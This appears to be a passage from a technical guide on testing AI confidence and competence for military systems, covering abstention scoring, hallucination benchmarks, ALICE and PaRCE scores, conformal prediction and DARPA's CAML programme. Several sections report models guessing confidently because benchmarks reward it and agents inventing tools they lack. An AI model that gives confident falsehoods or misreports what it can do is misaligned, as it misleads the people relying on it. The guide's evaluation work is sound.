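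Researchers disagree about which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study that favoured stated percentages, one that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favoured agreement. It also found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers. Testers should therefore test the source that the fielded system will use.

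### Running the test

The test needs questions with checkable answers, such as the maximum load of a bridge listed in an engineering manual. Testers ask each question, then ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, using the same wording every time. They record the answer, the stated confidence and whether the model was right, was wrong or declined to answer.

Replies are hard to grade accurately by simple text matching. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a program that looks for an exact match will reject a correct answer that is missing from its list. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked two graders against human-reviewed labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97 percent, and a simple matching program on 84 percent. The program also searched the first sentence for a phrase such as "I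 don't know", and would have missed many replies in which a model declined less directly.

Testers can then calculate ECE and the Brier score for the answered questions, as they would for a detector's boxes. But neither measure shows whether the model declined the right questions, so they also need a scoring rule that makes guessing costly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is above zero only when p is above 75 percent. For any threshold t, the penalty that has this effect is t ÷ (1 − t), so a threshold of 50 percent needs a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90 percent a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues' preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.)

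The rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Here each answers the same 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 percent | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| B | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 percent | 54 − 18 = 36 |

Model B was right on 54 of the 60 questions it answered, or 90 percent (95 percent interval 80 to 95 percent), so its answers were worth having under this rule. Model A would have an ECE of zero if it stated 70 percent confidence for every answer, but under this rule it should have declined every question.

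Testers should set the confidence threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do, as with the threshold for referring images to an analyst. The prompt should tell the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, and testers should repeat the same questions at several thresholds. A model that follows this rule will answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and will never decline a question at 50 percent and then answer it at 90 percent.

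### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this is why language models continue to produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer.

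Some gaps in a model's knowledge are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model is likely to make errors about arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The location of a supply depot that appears in a single report is the same kind of fact. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

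Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and penalise wrong answers accordingly. They think adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

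The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks or whether models will follow a stated rule. According to Moon, four leading models in the Nature paper's case study declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at 75 and 90 percent all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

Moon got less encouraging results from 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters, which he tested on short factual questions. At a confidence threshold of 75 percent, all 12 lost points overall, between 0.23 and 1.08 per question. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions the models declined to answer from 20 to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the share by less than one percentage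 point, so the models abstained because the option was offered and not because of the threshold.

A model can score well even if it doesn't decline more questions when the confidence threshold rises. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model in Moon's study, scored above zero, but it declined 40 percent of questions at a threshold of 50 percent and 37 percent at a threshold of 90 percent. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

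Training might correct this. Moon trained one model on two thresholds, and it answered 17 percent of questions at a threshold of 30 percent but 31 percent at the stricter threshold of 50 percent. When he trained it on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, though he ran that version only once. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a similar method for mathematics, with five different rewards for declining. The learned caution can be fragile. Moon's first trained model answered 1 percent of questions at a threshold of 75 percent, but more than 93 percent when he added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Testers should therefore use the exact prompt that the unit will use.

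A programme can also apply the threshold in separate software. The model answers every question, the software recalibrates its P(True) score, and the user sees only the answers that score above the threshold. In Moon's test, 46, 17 and 4 percent of answers passed thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. Recalibration needs labelled questions similar to those the model will receive in service. When Moon recalibrated on general trivia and applied the result to a different set of questions at a 75 percent threshold, the outcome was worse than declining every question.

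Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined is crude, because some errors do far more harm than others, and a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. They say that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark, which serves many users. A military tester with one mission in mind can more easily match penalties to harm, for example by setting a higher penalty for a wrong minefield location than for a wrong date.

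### Results for current models

The broadest public figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The main index gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and runs from −100 to 100. This scoring sets a confidence threshold of 50 percent, above which answering has a higher expected score than declining.

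Scores have risen quickly since *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero then, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

Accuracy and the index can still rank models differently. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57 percent, but an index of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. The index is the share right minus the share wrong, so GPT-5.5 must have been wrong on about 37 percent of the questions, or roughly six in seven of those it did not get right.

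Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67 percent and an index of 43, so by the same calculation it answered about 24 percent of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would have scored about 67 − 72 = −5, slightly worse than declining every question. It might have declined more questions under a stricter rule, but a unit that needs 75 percent confidence can't rely on its score of 43.

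Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1 percent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

Training a model to reason can improve its answers but make its stated confidence less trustworthy. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters, a task DeepSeek-V3 failed. But developers often reward such models only for reaching the right answer, so training penalizes a confident mistake no more than a cautious one. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

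The choice of training reward makes a large difference to calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training produced better calibration when it rewarded both right answers and accurate confidence than when it rewarded only right answers. Rewarding calibration alone failed. A model could, for example, earn a perfect calibration score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. Rewarding a model for declining to answer gave weaker calibration than the combined reward, and could discourage the model from attempting hard problems.

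Retraining can repair some of the damage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* fine-tuned reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately, then averaged the stated confidence across repeated answers that agreed. ECE fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions similar to the training data and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on others. Both results are still above the 5-point limit that the drone's programme set for its detector.

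Concern about the effects of later training goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI's charts showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning. Moon found a similar change in newer open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points when developers trained them on people's preferences between answers, while their accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference.

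### Military question sets

Published military tests tend to measure what a model knows or whether it will answer. For *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) built a set of 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions from public American doctrine and defence news. Language models wrote the questions, and GPT-5 filtered them. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, provided 96 percent of the funding and employs three of the eight authors.

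Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the questions, and all 400 passed. However, a question could fail one criterion and still pass, so some of the 400 may contain factual errors.

Park and colleagues scored the multiple-choice questions by accuracy and had a second language model grade the open answers for qualities such as correctness and completeness. Neither score accounts for confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 92 percent and the team's own model 86 percent. A model that knew 81 percent of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would also score 86 percent on average. Testers could expose such guesses by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option and deducting 3 points for a wrong answer, so that each blind guess would lose 2 points on average.

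*ARMOR 2025* (2026), which covers the legal and ethical standards in military doctrine, also used language models to write its questions. Three models each wrote a third of the questions, and people inspected every one. The other models made the most errors on the questions GPT wrote, so the choice of which model writes the questions affects how hard a test is.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports whether 34 models answered the 221 human-written questions in its main test. Researchers at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military language models, asked U.S. Army veterans for realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. They did not measure confidence or check in this test whether the answers were right. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 percent of the questions and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent.

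Their way of counting is also useful for confidence tests. It separates safety or policy refusals, evasive replies, blank replies, and replies in which the model lacks the information to answer. Under the rule with a 3-point penalty, a policy refusal earns zero, the same as an honest "I don't know". A model that refused every question would therefore outscore model A in the earlier example, which was right 70 percent of the time. Testers who count the two kinds of reply together could mistake a policy restriction for good judgement about what the model knows.

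A second question set from FitzGerald and colleagues shows the opposite problem. A language model generated its 1,047 questions, and many turned out to be unanswerable. One asked about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming the carrier. DeepSeek R1 answered 67 percent of the set and reported a lack of information on only 1.6 percent. A higher answer rate is worse on unanswerable questions, but FitzGerald and colleagues did not count how many there were. A confidence test should deliberately include some unanswerable questions, with "I don't know" as the correct response.

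Since DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, an American programme has to set its own requirements for such a test.

### Long answers and tasks with many steps

A single percentage is as ambiguous for an answer with many claims as it was for an image with several missiles. If a summary makes 20 claims and each has an independent 97 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 54 percent. The request for confidence therefore has to specify whether the model should rate each claim or the whole answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an answer with any falsehood as an error, but add that it would be natural to count the falsehoods.

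For most summaries, testers learn more by asking for a confidence figure for each claim and having officers check each claim against the source reports. This produces a lot of data, but much less than the number of claims suggests, because a single misread date can make five claims wrong. If the correlation within a summary is 0.3, then by the formula used earlier for video clips, 1,000 claims from 50 summaries are equivalent to about 149 independent ones. Scores for the claims don't cover omissions, so testers still have to report the summary's recall.

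The usual ways of measuring a model's confidence work less well on long tasks such as planning. Two good plans may use different roads, so disagreement between runs doesn't mean that either is wrong. A plan may also run to thousands of tokens, and the probabilities of most of them have little to do with whether the plan will work.

Testers can ask an agent for its chance of success before it starts a task and compare this with the share of repeated runs that succeed. *Position* describes this method for single questions. Suppose the agent states 80 percent and succeeds in 11 of 20 runs. The 95 percent interval for its true success rate is 34 to 74 percent, so the agent was overconfident on that task. Testers need many such tasks to measure calibration, and each one may take hours to run and reset.

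The confidence an agent states at the start of a task also goes out of date. If a supply depot rejects the agent's fuel request at step three, the agent's chance of finishing the task may fall from 80 percent to 20 percent. Testers should ask for its confidence again at fixed points and measure calibration separately at each one, because the tasks still running at step ten exclude those that have already failed.

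Agents also need tests in which the right action is to stop. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a benchmark by Yin and colleagues that gives a model a request with either no software tool or only an unsuitable one. Training models to reason made them more likely to invent a tool or misuse the one they had, even when they were trained only on mathematics problems. Testers could ask a military agent how many artillery shells are at a depot but give it access only to the fuel database. The agent should report that it can't find out, and any number it gives counts as wrong.

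## How to test competence

"Competence" usually means the ability to do a job. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies this meaning to machines, defining competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from an agent if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Military knowledge tests for language models measure competence in this sense and give each model an overall mark, as an exam does for an officer.

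*Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) defines competence in a narrower, technical sense, as the probability that a model's error on a single input is below a tolerance the user chooses. A model might have a competence of 0.95 on an image of a truck in the desert and 0.20 on an image of the same truck in snow. An analyst needs an estimate of this probability during the flight, before the ground truth is known, so testers have to find out beforehand whether the estimates will be accurate.

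The CDAO's 2022 briefing may have taken the word "competence" from Rajendran and LeVine's paper, but Elliott cited no source for it. Rajendran and LeVine worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also built VORTEX, a tool for testing models on streaming video that appears in the briefing. The slide also puts "competence" next to "confidence calibration", which suits the technical meaning.

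### Choosing the tolerance

In symbols, competence on an input x is

P(E(true answer, model's answer) < δ | x)

where E is an error function, which assigns a number to each kind of mistake, and δ is the tolerance. The user can also set a minimum probability ε, and the model then counts as competent on an input if the probability exceeds ε.

Suppose the model labels a picture "tank", with probabilities of 0.55 for a tank, 0.35 for an armoured carrier and 0.10 for a bus. The model's confidence is 0.55. But if the analyst only needs to know whether the vehicle is armoured, mistaking a carrier for a tank doesn't matter. The error function is then 0 when the true and predicted vehicles are both armoured or both unarmoured, and 1 otherwise. With any δ between 0 and 1, competence is 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90. If ε is 0.80, the model is competent to report that the vehicle is armoured, but not to identify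 it as a tank, because 0.55 is below the threshold.

Ordinary confidence is the special case in which every wrong label counts as an error of 1. Tolerances suit quantities even better. A model that estimates a truck's position might have a 95 percent chance of being within 100 metres and a 40 percent chance of being within 20 metres. That estimate is good enough for sending a patrol but not for aiming artillery.

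Widening the tolerance can only raise competence, and a wide enough tolerance makes every model competent on everything. The supplier should therefore not choose the tolerance. The people who will use the answers should agree on the error function and the tolerance before the test.

### How the ALICE score works

Nobody can calculate competence directly in service, because the true answer is unknown. Rajendran and LeVine's method for estimating it, the ALICE score, takes its name from the initials of the paper's title:

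max_j (1 − F_j(d_j)) × Σ_j 1[E(c_j, f̂(x)) < δ] × p(c_j | x, D)

Here c_j is the j-th possible label, f̂(x) is the model's output, and D is the event that the input comes from the same distribution as the training data. The score has three parts, each for a different source of uncertainty.

The part before the sum estimates how familiar the input is, which Rajendran and LeVine call distributional uncertainty. Each layer of a neural network turns the image into a list of numbers. For each class, the software takes the training images that the model assigned to that class and fits a bell-shaped cloud (a multivariate Gaussian) to their lists from the second-to-last layer. It then measures the new image's distance d_j from each cloud, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. F_j(d_j) is the share of training images that are closer to the cloud than the new image is. If half of the training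 images are farther from the tank cloud than the new image is, and fewer are farther from the other clouds, the familiarity is 0.50.

The last part, p(c_j | x, D), covers data uncertainty, such as when classes look alike. It comes from a second, simpler classifier that the developer trains on the numbers from the same layer. This classifier would produce the probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 in the example.

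The middle part is 1 if the model's answer is tolerable for label c_j, and 0 if not. Rajendran and LeVine link it to model uncertainty, the risk that the model has learned the task badly. Suppose a poorly trained model labels the same picture "bus" with a confidence of 0.99. That answer is tolerable only if the vehicle is a bus. The second classifier gives "bus" a probability of 0.10, so the ALICE score can't exceed 0.10.

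For the answer "tank", the sum is 0.90. A familiarity of 1 leaves the score at 0.90, and a familiarity of 0.50 halves it to 0.45. The score is meant as a lower bound, because it assumes that the model is never competent on unfamiliar inputs. If the model gives a tolerable answer to 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs, its true competence at a familiarity of 0.50 is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.75. Rajendran and LeVine would rather underestimate competence than overestimate it, but an analyst will then have to check many pictures that the model got right.

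The familiarity is also a rank among the training images, not quite a probability. Suppose a third of the training images show tanks, and all of these are closer to the tank cloud than any other image. A tank at the median distance for tanks is closer than five-sixths of the training images, so its familiarity is 0.83 although nothing about it is unusual. Testers therefore have to check the finished score against results.

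ALICE works only for classifiers, and Rajendran and LeVine left object detection to future work. For the drone, a team could crop the image to each box the detector draws and classify the crop, but the score would not cover vehicles the detector missed.

### What the experiments found

Rajendran and LeVine compared ALICE with the model's own confidence and with Trust Score, which compares an input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the next most likely class. They ranked the test images by each score and calculated average precision, counting an image as positive if the model's error was within tolerance. When the size of the error could vary, they averaged the results over 100 tolerances.

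| Test | Model's confidence | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained network, 12 percent accurate | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| The same network, well trained | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Larger network, trained for too long | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Nine in ten images from an unfamiliar set | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Larger network after five rounds of training, answers simply right or wrong | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
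| The same network after 100 rounds | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The biggest gain comes from a network that nobody would deploy, so the fourth row is more relevant to a military buyer. In that test, the network had learned to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, but most of the test images showed house numbers. When Rajendran and LeVine removed the familiarity factor, the result fell from 0.87 to 0.10, no better than a random ranking.

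Another experiment used only 5 percent of the training images for five of ten classes. All the methods predicted the model's competence about equally well on the other five classes, but only ALICE could predict it on the depleted ones. That is encouraging for military data, where the most dangerous vehicles are often the rarest.

The first three rows use an error function that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. This favours ALICE, because it is the only method compared that can take the error function and tolerance into account. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, as in the last two rows, Trust Score does about as well as ALICE, and it did slightly better in several such tests on handwritten digits.

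The NeurIPS reviews of *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (2019) concern an earlier draft. One reviewer said the test of unfamiliar inputs was too easy, because a model trained on grey digits only had to distinguish them from colour photographs. The published paper moved that test to an appendix and added the house numbers, which are also in colour. Even so, a house number differs from an aeroplane much more than this year's truck differs from last year's. The same reviewer found the distinction between distributional and data uncertainty unclear.

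Another reviewer thought the draft used the word "calibration" too generously. The published version sorts the scores into ten groups and reports that the scores match the share of competent answers fairly well at several stages of training.

The third reviewer made the most damaging point, that the familiarity factor evaluates the data rather than the model, so any method could use it. A fairer baseline would have been the model's ordinary confidence multiplied by the same factor. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the rest of the formula contributes to the gain on unfamiliar images.

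### Running the test

Testers need three kinds of labelled input: familiar, unfamiliar, and familiar but degraded by blur, poor light or compression. They run the model and the competence estimator on every input, mark whether each answer is within tolerance, and group the answers by competence score. For each group, they then compare the average score with the share of answers within tolerance, as in a reliability diagram.

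Suppose the test has 600 familiar, 200 degraded and 200 unfamiliar images, each from a different clip.

| Average competence score | Images | Within tolerance | Share within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 470 | 94 percent |
| 0.75 | 200 | 144 | 72 percent |
| 0.45 | 150 | 81 | 54 percent |
| 0.15 | 150 | 60 | 40 percent |

The high scores are about right and the lowest are much too cautious, as one would expect from a method that assumes the model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. But even a high score can be too high for unfamiliar images. Suppose the top group contains 440 familiar images, of which 427 are within tolerance, and 60 unfamiliar ones, of which 43 are. On the unfamiliar images, only 72 percent of the answers are tolerable, despite a score of 0.95. The rate for the whole group is still 94 percent because so few of its images are unfamiliar.

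The drone's programme requires a warning on at least 80 percent of clips from unfamiliar settings and on at most 5 percent of clips from familiar ones. If the software warns whenever the score is below 0.60, it warns on the 300 clips in the bottom two groups. If 130 of these are unfamiliar, 140 degraded and 30 familiar, the estimator just meets the limit on familiar clips, with warnings on 30 of 600 (5 percent), but fails the requirement on unfamiliar ones, with warnings on 130 of 200 (65 percent).

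That pass mark is incomplete, because the model may handle an unfamiliar clip well. Testers should also count how many errors came with a warning. The model made 245 errors, and 159 of them (65 percent) were among the 300 images with warnings. The other 141 warnings were needless. An analyst who finds that nearly half of the warnings are needless may start to ignore them all.

### The risk-coverage curve

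If the software passes low-scoring images to a person, the model answers fewer images but makes fewer mistakes. A risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong or outside the tolerance. Testers start with the inputs that have the highest competence scores and recalculate the risk as they add lower-scoring ones. The groups above give four points on the curve.

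| Images answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 percent | 30 | 6.0 percent |
| 700 | 70 percent | 86 | 12.3 percent |
| 850 | 85 percent | 155 | 18.2 percent |
| 1,000 | 100 percent | 245 | 24.5 percent |

The risk would stay near 24.5 percent at every coverage if the scores were random, while a perfect ranking would keep it at zero until the model had answered all 755 images it could get right. If the mission can accept an error rate of 6 percent, the model can answer half the images and an analyst has to check the other 500, which takes more than four hours at 30 seconds each.

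The curve can change which model a buyer should choose. Suppose a rival model has a risk of 20 percent at full coverage but 12 percent at half coverage. The rival is the better choice if the model must answer everything. But if the unit has enough analysts to check half of the images, the original model makes half as many mistakes on the rest.

Some reports summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. The risk at the planned coverage is more useful, because the area gives weight to coverages that the unit will never use. The curve also does not show whether the scores are calibrated. Halving every score would not change the order of the images, so the curve would stay the same.

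As with recalibration, testers should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the risk on another. The risk also depends on the mix of images. In the top group, it is 3 percent on familiar images and 28 percent on unfamiliar ones, which make up 12 percent of the group, so the overall risk is 6 percent. If the drone moved to a new region and half of the images above the threshold were unfamiliar, the overall risk would rise to about 16 percent.

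### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the narrower task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) divides the methods into four types. Some adjust the classifier's own scores, and others model the density of the training data and flag inputs from sparse regions. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training classes, as ALICE does. Reconstruction-based methods train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild images, on the assumption that it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

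Pohland and Tomlin's own method, PaRCE, uses an autoencoder to estimate competence as defined by Rajendran and LeVine, with the strictest tolerance, under which the label must be right. The score is the classifier's highest class probability multiplied by the estimated probability that the image is familiar. For each class, that familiarity is

1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ) ÷ σ − z)

where ℓ is the image's reconstruction error, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that error for the class on held-back familiar images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. PaRCE averages the result over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.02 for every class, and z is 0. An image with an error of 0.10 gets a familiarity of almost exactly 1, one with 0.20 gets 0.50, and one with 0.24 gets 0.02.

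The developer chooses z so that the average competence score equals the model's accuracy on the held-back images. This is a weak form of calibration, as the constant score of 0.73 showed, and the developer uses no unfamiliar images to set z. Testers should still check the scores group by group.

Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with 11 other methods, though not with ALICE. They trained one classifier on pictures of an uninhabited moon, then gave it pictures of an inhabited one. They trained another on German speed limit signs for 30 kilometres an hour and above, then gave it signs for 20. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

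| Method | Moon: correct answers against unfamiliar images | Moon: correct answers against ordinary mistakes | Road signs: correct answers against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of classifiers | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

PaRCE was easily the best at recognising the inhabited moon, but slightly worse than plain confidence at spotting ordinary mistakes on familiar images. On the road signs it only matched plain confidence, perhaps because a sign for 20 looks so much like the others that the autoencoder can rebuild it well. A new vehicle that resembles an old one could cause the same difficulty. To catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar moon images, PaRCE had to flag 8 percent of the correctly classified images, which is above the drone's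 5 percent limit.

Speed could rule out some methods. The drone's detector already uses 70 of the 100 milliseconds available for each frame, leaving 30. PaRCE reportedly took 27 milliseconds on the moon pictures and 93 on the road signs, apparently per image. An ensemble took 1.5 seconds on the road signs.

Developers can roughly guarantee how often an out-of-distribution detector will flag familiar images by mistake. If they set the threshold so that 5 percent of held-back familiar images trigger a warning, about 5 percent of new familiar images will too, as long as conditions stay the same. They can't guarantee what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because nobody can sample in advance from everything the drone might meet. A test with snow and desert images gives a detection rate for those two settings, and the rate for a flooded town could be quite different.

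An image's unfamiliarity is also a poor proxy for model error. The model may easily recognise a truck whose fresh paint makes it unfamiliar, and may misidentify a tank half hidden behind a wall even though that kind of image is familiar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a stronger guarantee. Instead of one label, the software returns a set of labels, and the user chooses how often the set must contain the true one. To get a 90 percent guarantee, the developer takes a set of labelled images that the model did not train on and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. With n images, the cutoff is the k-th smallest of these values, where

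k = (n + 1) × 0.90, rounded up

With 99 images, k is 90. If the 90th value is 0.70, the software includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. For the vehicle in the earlier example, it would return "tank or armoured carrier" and leave out "bus".

The method works with any model, though a bad one will produce long sets that are of little use. The guarantee requires the new image and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for independent pictures from the same conditions but not for consecutive frames from a few clips.

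The promised 90 percent is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90 percent of vehicles are in the desert, where the sets contain the true label 94 percent of the time, and 10 percent are in snow, where the sets contain it 54 percent of the time. The overall rate is 90 percent, but for a commander in the snow, the sets omit the true label almost half the time. If half of the vehicles are later in snow, the overall rate drops to 74 percent. The developer can calculate a separate cutoff for each terrain, but this requires labelled images from each and a way to recognise the terrain.

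The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each set size either. Out of 100 images, 60 might get a single label, which is right for 52 of them, and 40 might get longer sets, which contain the right label for 38. The total is 90, but the single labels, which an analyst is most likely to act on, are right only 87 percent of the time. The rate also depends on which labelled images the developer used. Its standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 images and about one with 999.

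If an enemy fields a vehicle that is not on the list of labels, no set of those labels can contain the right answer. Rajendran and LeVine's definition sets the error to infinity in this case, so the model is never competent on such a vehicle, but the estimator still has to detect that the vehicle is unfamiliar.

| Method | Output | Guarantee | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | A warning that the input is unfamiliar | A chosen rate of false warnings on familiar inputs | When the familiar conditions change |
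| Conformal prediction | A set of labels | The set contains the true label at a chosen average rate | When new inputs differ from the labelled ones, or an opponent selects them |
| ALICE and PaRCE | A probability that the error is tolerable | None | Does not apply; testers must measure how accurate the scores are |

A programme can combine these methods. For example, the software could return conformal sets for familiar images and refer unfamiliar ones to the analyst. The developer would then have to calculate the conformal cutoff from images that passed the familiarity check, because the check changes the mix of inputs.

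### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, tried to build machines that assess their own competence. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme and illustrated it with a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports 90 percent accuracy at distinguishing people from objects in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

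The statistics favour the second car, although it has less experience. If it was right 98 times out of 99, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy is 94.5 to 99.8 percent, compared with 88.0 to 91.7 percent for a car that was right 900 times out of 1,000. The passenger should worry more about whether those 99 attempts included rain as heavy as tonight's.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reports contracts totaling $20.9 million for SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA's idea of competence was broader than Rajendran and LeVine's. According to its *CAML*, a system would have knowledge of its abilities, the conditions in which it had learned them, and its own strategies for a task.

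BAE Systems delivered its first software, MindfuL, in 2020. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives an example of a report the software was meant to produce, in which it recommends manual override because a vehicle has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 percent accuracy. This result covers a type of weather rather than one image, so it is closer to a row in a table of recall by condition than to an ALICE score.

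Israelsen and colleagues list the four measures that DARPA asked contractors to report. "Coverage" here means the share of influences on competence that the system identifies. Correctness is whether it knows the effect of each influence, fidelity is whether it predicts competence accurately, and reliability is whether the machine maintains its stated level of competence.

Planer and Sierchio (2022), two BAE Systems researchers, published results for the first three in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*. They tested a network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated car, which had to swerve if anything was within eight metres. They generated 80,000 images with conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

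| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Above 95 percent |
| Correctness, predicting the single strategy the network would use | 90 percent |
| Correctness, predicting the likely mix of strategies | 100 percent |
| Fidelity, with a summary of a few combinations of conditions | 80 percent |
| Fidelity, with all the conditions that the software had learned | 99 percent |

A "strategy" here is a group of similar patterns of activity inside the network. If the network uses a pattern in the dark that it normally uses in sunshine, something has probably gone wrong.

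The short summaries had much lower fidelity than the full version, which is a problem for the whole programme because DARPA wanted reports that people could easily understand. The results come from a contractor's two-page paper about its own product, and the paper gives no reliability figure. Coverage above 95 percent is easier to achieve in a simulator, where the researchers control the weather and have a list of every condition, than on a real road. Planer and Sierchio say that they used the Brier score to measure fidelity, but they do not explain how they turned it into a percentage for which higher is better.

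Israelsen and colleagues worked on agents that plan, such as a delivery vehicle that has to evade pursuers. Such an agent can simulate a trip many times and report how often it succeeds. If it escapes in 85 of 100 simulated trips, its estimated competence is 0.85. But the simulation relies on the agent's own model of the world, so an agent with wrong assumptions about the pursuers will also misjudge its competence. A low estimate may mean either that the roads are difficult or that the planning software stopped before it found a good route.

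Testers can compare these estimates with the results of real or independently simulated trips and calculate a Brier score. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a good score doesn't mean the agent is good at its job.

In March 2023, DOT&E's *CAML* (2023) described the programme on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office. DARPA now lists it as complete.

### Choosing between models that disagree

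Competence scores can also help settle disagreements between models. Suppose one model was trained on desert footage and another on snow footage. Over a snowfield, the desert model labels a vehicle "tank" with a confidence of 0.90, and the snow model labels it "bus" with a confidence of 0.70. Software that follows the more confident model reports a tank. If the software first discards models with a low competence score on that image, it will probably discard the desert model and report a bus.

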